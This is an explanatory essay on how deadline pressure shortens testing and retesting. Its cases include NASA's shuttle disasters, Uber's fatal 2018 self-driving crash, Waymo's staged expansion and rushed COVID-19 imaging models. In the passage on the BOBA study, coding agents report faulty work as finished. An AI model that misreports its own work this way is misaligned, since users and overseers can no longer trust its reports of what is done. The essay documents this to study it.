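# Time pressure and skipped testing in high-stakes AI projects

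## What repeated testing does, and how time pressure cuts it short

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that drive cars, read medical scans, sort contracts or write software almost always have faults at first, so developers test them, repair the faults they find, and test them again. This cycle can take weeks or months, and AI projects often lack that time because a rival is about to publish, a launch date is already public, an epidemic is spreading, or a government has given an order. A team under this pressure can run far fewer trials and still call its system tested, or it can skip the retest after a repair and release the system straight away to people outside the organisation that built it.

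It is easier to show that a team was in a hurry than that the hurry caused a failure. Documents may record a shortened test or a fixed date, but rarely whether a longer test would have caught the fault.

### Before release, after release, or too late

Developers fix some errors before release, when a repair takes only working time, and others after release, when users have already encountered them. Some errors cannot be corrected, because the failure itself removes the chance to try again.

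Correcting a product after release protects only its later users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a simple example. The company designed it to learn from the way 18-to-24-year-olds talked to it, and Rotner, Hodge and Danley (2020) recount in *AI Fails* that within hours it was repeating some users' racist and sexist statements. Microsoft staff had to modify it. Similarly, some side effects of a drug come to light only once it is on the market, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods.

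Errors that cannot be corrected are rare in ordinary software but familiar in spaceflight, and some writers argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause one on a far larger scale. Testing is worthwhile because it reveals errors early, when they are easy to fix. How many it reveals early depends on the number of trials and on what happens after each repair.

### How much a clean test proves

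If a system fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

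Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their own series of operations. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can say with 95% confidence only that the complication rate is below about 3%.

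If an AI system passes 12,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/12,000, or 0.025%. If the team had stopped after 1,000 clean trials, it could still have truthfully reported no failures, but the bound would be 0.3%, twelve times as high. At 100 million uses a day, the bound works out to 25,000 failures daily after the longer test and 300,000 after the shorter one. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the test alone cannot establish that.

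All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Testers of a chatbot ask the questions they have thought of, in their own language and in good faith. The public also asks questions the testers didn't think of, in other languages and sometimes in bad faith. A clean run also means little if nobody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports "zero events", reviewers ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. The same questions apply to AI tests with little change.

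There is also a limit to what testing can prove. To bound a failure rate at one in a billion through repeated testing, a team would need three billion trials without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software requires, because it would take far too much testing. Developers of such systems also need other evidence, such as analysis of the design and independent back-ups.

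A failure during the test complicates the count, because the team repairs the fault and the earlier clean trials were run on the old version of the system. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked on this problem after discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. That takes about 4,600 clean trials (at 99% confidence the constant is 4.6 instead of 3), and the company had a simulator that both sides accepted as representative of real demands.

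Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the same test after a repair, as if the software were new, can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor. Under one of the rules they propose, software that fails on the 1,000th trial must pass 5,635 further trials without failure after the repair, more than the original test required. The number rises to 6,634 if the failure comes on the first trial and falls to 2,033 if it comes at the end of the original test. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that these figures leave out the chance that the repair adds a serious new fault. On a project with a deadline, an early failure lengthens the next test, and the repair takes time from the same schedule.

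### Why the repaired system needs its own test

A second example tracks the number of defects in a system that starts with 20. Each round of testing finds half of the remaining defects, the team repairs everything it finds, and one repair in ten adds a new defect. Each round therefore leaves 55% of the defects it started with. The figures are averages, so they include fractions.

| Round | Defects at the start | Repairs made | New defects from repairs | Defects left |
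|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 1.8 |

If the team stops after one round, its records look excellent, with ten faults found and all ten repaired. But the system still ships with 11 defects, including one that the repairs introduced. However many rounds the team runs, the system ships with its most recent repairs untested.

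The table also suggests why teams are tempted to cut the later rounds. The first round lowers the total by nine and the fourth by only one and a half. If each round takes two weeks, the fourth seems a poor use of time to anyone counting defects. But the count doesn't measure how dangerous each defect is, and the fourth round may be worth running if the remaining defects are the dangerous ones.

One bad repair in ten is a reasonable middle value. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes the software-quality researcher Capers Jones, who puts the share of repairs that contain a new defect at roughly 7%, and at more than 20% in some very complex and badly structured programs. At 20%, the four rounds above would leave 2.6 defects instead of 1.8. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied repairs to large operating systems, including Linux. They found that at least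 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled repairs for defects discovered after release were incorrect and affected users. Their measure is broader than Jones's because it also counts repairs that fail to cure the old defect. They also found that 27% of the incorrect repairs came from developers who had never worked on those files before. The assumption that every round finds half of the remaining defects is probably optimistic, because defects that survive several rounds tend to be hard to find.

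Developers have extra reasons to retest AI systems. They often repair a model by training it further, which can shift behaviour unrelated to the problem they are fixing, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Rotner and colleagues point out that the data and versions of an AI model change all the time, and that even its designers may not know which factors drive its decisions.

AI increasingly writes repairs and additions too. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave coding agents, AI programs that edit software on request, 199 tasks on an existing program and then ran the program's full set of tests. In 16% of cases, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 broke tests that had previously passed. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did so in 27%. Nearly all the tasks were new features and none were bug fixes, so these figures don't measure how often repairs go wrong, but they do show what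 a team risks if it tests only the part it meant to change.

### Where the pressure comes from

Competition is the best-known source of haste in AI, and it can give each developer a reason to test less than it would without rivals. A fixed launch date can also cut testing short, because much of the testing comes near the end of a project and loses time when design or training overruns. Investors may want a product on sale before the next round of funding. In an emergency, waiting does immediate, visible harm, whereas an undetected fault does harm only later. A political order can impose a deadline set by someone outside the project who doesn't know how much spare time the schedule has.

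Under time pressure, teams usually cut the steps that come last or depend on other people. The system can still work in a demonstration without them. Teams skip the retest after the final repair, or they drop external validation, which means testing a model on data from places or people not involved in building it. They give outside testers days instead of the weeks the testers requested, or release the system to everyone at once instead of starting with a few users as planned.

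### Challenger and Columbia

The most closely studied cases of schedule pressure affecting safety come from NASA, the American space agency. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber-like rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, had failed. The evening before, engineers from the contractor had objected to the launch because of the forecast cold, but NASA managers went ahead. A presidential commission described NASA as under severe schedule pressure and said its managers had broken the agency's own rules.

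The sociologist Diane Vaughan started with the same view but abandoned it. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes working through an archive of more than 122,000 pages and finding that NASA's rules allowed several of the supposed violations. For example, the commission had been angry that a manager repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint before flights, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that followed an extra engineering review.

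Vaughan found a repeating sequence rather than rule-breaking, and her verdict is "mistake, not misconduct". In each round, a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, and engineers treated the damage as a sign of possible danger. They analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next flight succeeded, and that success became the precedent for accepting somewhat more damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a warning sign as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. The engineers who opposed the last launch had helped write the earlier assessments.

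Even under that verdict, schedule pressure was partly to blame. NASA routinely compromised between cost, schedule and safety, and it repeatedly postponed a permanent repair of the joint. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that as the launch rate rose, "we were just getting buried under all this stuff". Doubts were also lost in review, because day-long arguments at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. On this account, time pressure did its damage over years by changing what counted as normal, and an investigator who looks only for a broken rule on the final evening will miss most of it.

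Seventeen years later, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and struck its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, and again all seven crew died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the schedule NASA was trying to keep. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, and feared losing the support of the White House and Congress if it missed that date. To meet it, NASA had to complete ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date. Managers tried to recover time by reducing the extent of some testing, running more tasks in parallel, and skipping or deferring some tests that they had earlier called requirements, but by December 2002 the schedule had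 no spare time left.

Meanwhile, the test-fix-retest cycle had broken down. In October 2002, a large piece of foam had come off the same part of the tank on another flight and hit a booster. Managers asked for a report on the cause by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight as well. NASA thus flew two more missions without establishing the cause of a known defect.

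The argument for continuing to fly was that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. By the rule of three, 112 flights without such damage are compatible with a rate of up to 2.7%, or one flight in 37. Most of those flights were also not relevant trials. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later identified six earlier flights on which foam had come off that fitting. If every such loss carried the same risk, six without disaster would be compatible with a 39% chance of disaster on the next (this figure uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials).

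Engineers ran into the resemblance problem too. While *Columbia* was in orbit, they assessed the damage with a computer model called Crater, which earlier engineers had checked against pieces of debris of up to three cubic inches. They estimated that the piece that hit the wing was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest test piece. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle.

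The board found that the fixed date influenced many decisions in the months before the launch. It was more cautious about the handling of the foam strikes, saying only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" managers. The reduced tests and lost margin are documented, but the link between the date and the fatal misjudgement is an inference. It is a strong inference, because so many of the managers' questions during the flight concerned the effect on the next launch, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the pressure itself.

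### The case for speed

The same board wrote that aggressive schedules "are often a sign of a healthy institution", and it recommended keeping deadlines and regularly reviewing the risk they add. Delay can also harm people. If a scan-reading tool would save one life a week, another month of testing means about four more deaths, which is justified only if the defects it removes would have killed more people than that. People who argue for releasing medical or safety technology early are often making this calculation, and a blanket preference for more testing leaves it out. Whether more testing is worthwhile depends largely on which errors the team could still correct after release.

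Speed can also produce more correction, because releasing a system tests it in real use. Suppose the system with 100 million daily uses has a failure rate of 0.3% that a short test missed. Released to everyone, it fails 300,000 times on the first day. If the developer releases it to 1% of users first, it fails 3,000 times, which is enough to reveal the problem, and the developer can roll back the release by restoring the old version. Releasing small changes also makes faults easier to trace, since each fault has fewer possible causes. A company that releases weekly may go through this cycle of release and correction fifty times a year, compared with once for a company that releases annually.

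The advantage depends on somebody checking the work between steps. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests drawn from real software projects, with each request building on the code left by the last. The agents completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests but on average only 51% of the chains. They reported faulty work as finished, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code. When agents received a single outside message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code, average completion rose to 59%. After a successful repair, they did as well on the next request as if nothing had gone wrong.

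In keeping with the older software studies, the repairs also caused new faults, and the share of chains in which some previously working test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. The agents could not easily take over the checking, because they judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try out each piece of work before asking for the next. Their advice is an argument for short steps and against fast releases that nobody checks for faults. It also assumes that the user can try again after a fault.

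Safety failures can happen without rivalry. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 after an ill-prepared night crew mishandled a safety test, and the state that owned it had no competitor in its electricity market. In 1979 poor maintenance and a failure of procedure let anthrax escape from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. In 2003 the pressure on NASA came from its budget and a date it had set itself, not from another shuttle operator. A truce between competing AI developers would remove one reason to cut testing short, but a company could still announce a launch date that leaves no time for the last retest.

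## Uber's self-driving test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. A single Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The crash was probably the first fatal collision involving a self-driving car.

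The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the car failed and which safeguards were missing. Most of the evidence that the project was rushed comes from journalists.

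### The last six seconds

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects in that class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally keep moving along the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

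The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead. Later classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
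| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; one-second delay begins |
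| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time as she walked steadily from left to right, but the software kept erasing the past positions that would have shown her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

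Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", for emergencies that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or for a very abrupt increase in braking. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator had a chance to intervene, but no alert sounded. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the hazard remained after the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe.

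The delay took up most of the time left before impact, and the car travelled about 60 feet during it. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needed about 68 feet to stop from 43 mph, and it was roughly 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began. If the car had started braking then, and the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to act, it would have hit Herzberg at around 15 mph instead of 39. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that even a very late response could have made a large difference.

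The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

### The missing safeguards

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

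After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

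Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The driver watched the road while the second person noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a simpler tablet for the notes and removed the second person. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test vehicles. A spokesperson told CityLab (2018) that the second person had never been responsible for safety.

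That may have been true of the job description, but a passenger can still spot a pedestrian or notice that the driver is watching television. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. Raj Rajkumar, who leads self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon University, told CityLab that the car might have avoided Herzberg if the operator had seen her even half a second earlier.

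Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had driven that route 73 times in self-driving mode since her training.

The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who was responsible for safety, had no experience of safety management. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this hazard on a closed course with motorised dummies but did not prepare its software for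 it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their growing inattention, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not list deadlines or competition among the causes. The local prosecutor declined to charge Uber (techyes, 2019). Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment.

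### Evidence of haste

Five days after the crash, the *New York Times* published an investigation based on about 100 pages of internal documents and on people familiar with the project. A reprint of that report, *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), described cars that had trouble with construction zones and tall vehicles. Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions, when a human takes control. The self-driving company Waymo, which began as a Google project, had reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California. Uber's test route in Tempe was 11.2 miles long, so its target allowed almost one intervention per lap.

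Uber objected that miles per intervention did not measure the overall safety of its testing. The objection has some merit, because the figure depends on which roads a company chooses and how readily its operators step in. Setting a target for the figure can also do harm if a team meets it by letting the software keep driving in doubtful situations.

Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the project. According to Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, a summary of the *Times* investigation, staff wanted to impress him with a test ride planned for April 2018. The company was also collecting test miles faster, and its total rose from one million in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash. When Uber moved to one operator per car, some employees warned managers that operators would find it harder to stay alert. Uber said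 it had made the change slowly and still used two people for some tests.

The planned commercial launch added to the pressure, though accounts of the date differ. Autofile (2018), repeating the *Times* report, described pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018, while Matousek reported that Uber's stated goal was mid-2019.

Later reporting tied the test ride more directly to the car's braking. A forum post by TonyAlmeida, *Uber self-driving team was preparing for CEO demo before fatal crash*, quotes a news article about two internal messages. The first was a request for engineers to think about the rider's experience and to limit "bad experiences", such as sudden braking, to one per ride. The second, an email sent two days later, announced that Uber was turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. Uber's managers called this a safety measure, since needless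 hard braking can cause accidents. The order of the messages suggests but doesn't prove that the team turned off hard braking for the sake of the ride. Uber cited only false alarms when it explained the decision to the NTSB.

There is firmer evidence that Uber removed the second operator to gain miles. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reported that a pair of drivers could now log twice as many miles, which fits what Uber told investigators about running more vehicles. In 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, the commentator Brad Templeton went further and attributed the change to the coming demonstration. He argued that splitting the pairs would bring little lasting benefit, because drivers are easy to hire and projects usually run short of test cars instead. But it could produce more testing within weeks, and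 he thought the demonstration might explain such a rush. His argument is plausible, but it is an inference about motive.

Two former operators told CityLab about driving the same loops for shifts of eight to ten hours. One said some managers had pressed him to cover more distance and skip breaks. Uber said operators could rest whenever they needed to. Uber had fired both men for safety violations, which gave them a reason to resent the company, although one also said he had been proud of the work.

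The clearest warning came on 13 March, five days before the crash, when Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, emailed the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that in February a car had been damaged nearly every other day. Fortune (2018) quotes his complaint that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". Smart Cities Dive reported that he also said Uber had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one in which a car drove along a pavement. He urged the company to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

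Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the company records given to the NTSB. Those records list only 37 crashes and incidents over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. However, the records cover only cars in self-driving mode, and Miller may also have counted minor damage and accidents under human control.

This evidence shows that Uber was trying to collect miles quickly and that its staff had objected to one of the methods. It is much weaker evidence that the car would have been safe if Uber had moved more slowly. Removing the second operator is the decision most plausibly linked to both haste and the crash, because Uber could have kept that operator without solving any technical problem. Making Volvo's brakes work alongside Uber's software needed more engineering, and nothing published shows that Uber had put off that work to save time.

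### Why a road test is also a hazard

Developers test on public roads because traffic contains situations that nobody thinks to stage on a track. But the people in those situations haven't agreed to take part, and a failure the engineers learn from can also injure them. Their safety depends on the operator catching the failure before it hurts anyone.

People are poor at this kind of watching, and they get worse as the machine improves. After two uneventful hours, an operator begins to trust the car and is less alert than one who has to take over every mile. Researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB cites evidence of it from aviation, shipping and industrial control. J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, told CityLab that older systems were in some ways safer because they failed often enough to keep the driver engaged. Better software therefore doesn't automatically make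 a supervised road test safer, and removing the second operator as the software improves can be a mistake.

Road testing alone also cannot show that a car is safe enough to release. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a single death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers. The US human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering magazine's account of the study. Dividing 3 by that rate, a method known as the rule of three, gives the 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

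Uber's three million miles were about 1% of that distance. Even without the crash, they could have shown only that the fatality rate was below 100 deaths per 100 million miles, about 90 times the human rate. The crash makes the record look bad, but it doesn't establish the actual rate. Cars as dangerous as average human drivers would have had about a 3% chance of killing someone over the same distance. Uber's cars also had human supervisors, so the record doesn't measure the safety of the software alone.

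The calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini stresses this assumption in a mailing-list message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). But developers change the software constantly. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

Their result can support two opposite policies. One is to demand other evidence before a car enters traffic, such as simulations, closed-course tests and an outside review of the safety plan. The NTSB agreed and recommended that developers submit such plans to the federal road-safety regulator for evaluation. Submission was voluntary at the time, and 16 developers had sent a plan, although 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona required no application if a person was in the car.

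The other policy is to release self-driving cars and accept that certainty about their safety will come only afterward. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on US roads in 2018 and that human error was behind most of the crashes. If self-driving cars would prevent many of these deaths, delaying them would lead to deaths too. This argument is strongest for a car that already has good evidence of safety. Uber's car lacked that evidence in early 2018, and its test trips prevented no deaths.

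### Waymo's expansion in stages

Waymo's project began in 2009, years before Uber's, and the *Times* reporter told Cheddar that Uber was "racing to catch up". Waymo did not complete its first million miles with nobody behind the wheel until early 2023. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in those miles, and also cited other evidence, including reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well its cars avoided collisions. Its driverless total had reached 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo, and its cars were covering more than four million miles a week.

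Even that total is below 275 million miles, so Waymo's published comparisons mainly concern events that are more common than deaths and therefore take fewer miles to compare. US drivers caused about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a developer would need only about four million miles without an injury to show that its cars did no worse.

EVwire reports that over the 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 707 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 306 fewer in which an airbag went off. Both are reductions of 82%. That means roughly 155 injury crashes instead of about 860. Waymo also counts 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. In its previous update, it put that reduction at 92%. If the proportion is still similar, its cars had only about four such crashes, too few for a precise estimate.

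Waymo compares the crash rate of its driverless cars with that of human drivers on non-motorway streets in the areas where it operates. Matching the conditions matters because a car that works in sunny cities at moderate speeds should have fewer serious crashes than the national average. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, used a similar design on 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types so that good results in one type wouldn't hide bad results in another.

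The main weakness is that outsiders depend on Waymo for much of the data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, points out that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The federal crash database was also designed mainly to find defects, not to compare automated driving with human driving. Waymo (2025) explains that it updates its methods as research develops, so a change in the percentages between updates may not reflect a change in the cars.

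A Waymo self-driving car struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation, thevergetoday reported. Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact.

Waymo built up evidence before removing people from its cars. Its record doesn't prove that this patience made the cars safe, because Waymo also had different technology and an earlier start. Templeton argued on 4brad that going from two operators to one makes sense for a company that is nearly ready to use none, and in 2018 he thought only Waymo was that close.

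A company that tests cautiously at first can still have a serious accident later. In 2019 General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, still put two operators in each test car, according to Fortune (2019). By 2023 it was running cars with nobody inside to intervene. That October in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

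### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the Tempe crash. At a staff meeting later that year, Khosrowshahi said several times that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. The company resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car.

By then Uber had changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo so the factory-fitted emergency braking could stay on. Its software now kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber had shortened the one-second delay in steps, testing the effect, before removing the delay. The car would now brake hard even if that could only reduce the force of a collision. The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, though it had established this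 only at speeds up to 25 mph.

Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The result shows that Uber could fix the fault within months, but the company ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers had already studied closely. According to 4brad, insiders quoted in the press that autumn said many of the older problems remained.

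Uber also installed a new camera system that sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing over a safety concern. It set up a separate safety department under experienced managers, who expected a full safety management system to take four to five years to put in place. In December 2020, less than two years after testing resumed, Uber agreed to sell the self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

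## COVID-19 diagnosis models, 2020–2021

As COVID-19 spread in early 2020, hospitals had to work out which patients had the disease and which of those would become dangerously ill. Some hospitals had too few PCR tests, the standard laboratory test for the virus, and a first test sometimes missed an infection. Hospitals already used chest X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans in ordinary care, and researchers hoped that AI models could diagnose the disease from these images or predict from patient records who would need intensive care. "Doctors really didn't have a clue how to manage these patients," the epidemiologist Laure Wynants recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021).

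The rush to build COVID-19 models had little to do with commercial rivalry. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a living review, meaning that it is updated as new studies appear. It covered 31 models by 24 March 2020, 13 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 66 two weeks later. The last update, which runs to February 2021, counts 731, including repeat tests of existing models. A separate survey, *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, analysed 463 papers and classed only 12 as mature.

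Speed mattered because a scan-reading model was most useful while PCR tests were scarce. After the summer of 2020, testing was so widely available that Wynants and colleagues stopped appraising diagnostic models.

### What reviewers found in the papers

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest images. Their search covered the first nine months of 2020 and found 2,212 studies. They kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and just over 300 after reading the full papers. They then dropped every paper that described its methods too vaguely to be reproduced, which left 62 in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, according to the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*. None of the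 62 models was fit for clinical use.

The last round of exclusions was based on documentation, not on whether the models worked. The review's verdict therefore applies to 62 models rather than 2,212. MIT Technology Review's headline that none of the hundreds of tools had helped is broader than the review's finding.

The preprint, which covered 61 papers, gives more detailed counts. In 47 of them, the researchers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported validating their model on outside data, but one of these teams had used a collection that already contained its training images. Sixteen papers compared adults who had COVID-19 with a set of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

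Many teams relied on public image collections that accepted uploads from anyone, with no guarantee that the patients labelled as infected had COVID-19. Some collections were what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets", assembled from other collections and redistributed under a new name. A team that combined two of them could unknowingly train and test its model on the same images.

Roberts and colleagues blame the urgency of the pandemic for the use of data with obvious biases, and their co-author James Rudd told the University of Cambridge that some papers were "no doubt rushed". Both are reviewers' judgements about a whole literature, which are weaker evidence than a record of a particular team cancelling a planned test.

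The last update of the living review gives some reason to doubt that haste explains everything. It covered only prognostic models, which predict how an illness will develop. Wynants and colleagues rated 545 of the 606 models at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study probably made the model look better than it would be in practice. They rated 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. In April 2020, all 66 models reviewed were at high or unclear risk. Ten months later, the share among prognostic models was still 95%, although the review had accepted only peer-reviewed papers since July. Work on some of the later papers may have begun in the first rush, but their authors had more time to improve them.

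The most common fault was too little data. Half of the models were built with data from 414 patients or fewer, and typically only about 74 of those patients had the outcome the model was meant to predict, such as death. With so few cases, a model can overfit, meaning that it fits accidental patterns that do not recur in other patients. A quarter of the models had sound data and study design and failed only on the statistical analysis. A better analysis would probably have added days, rather than months, to those teams' work.

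Wynants and colleagues compared models by their C index. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Where the risk of bias was low, the C index ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in development studies and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations. Those validations all came from one study of 411 patients at a single British centre, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

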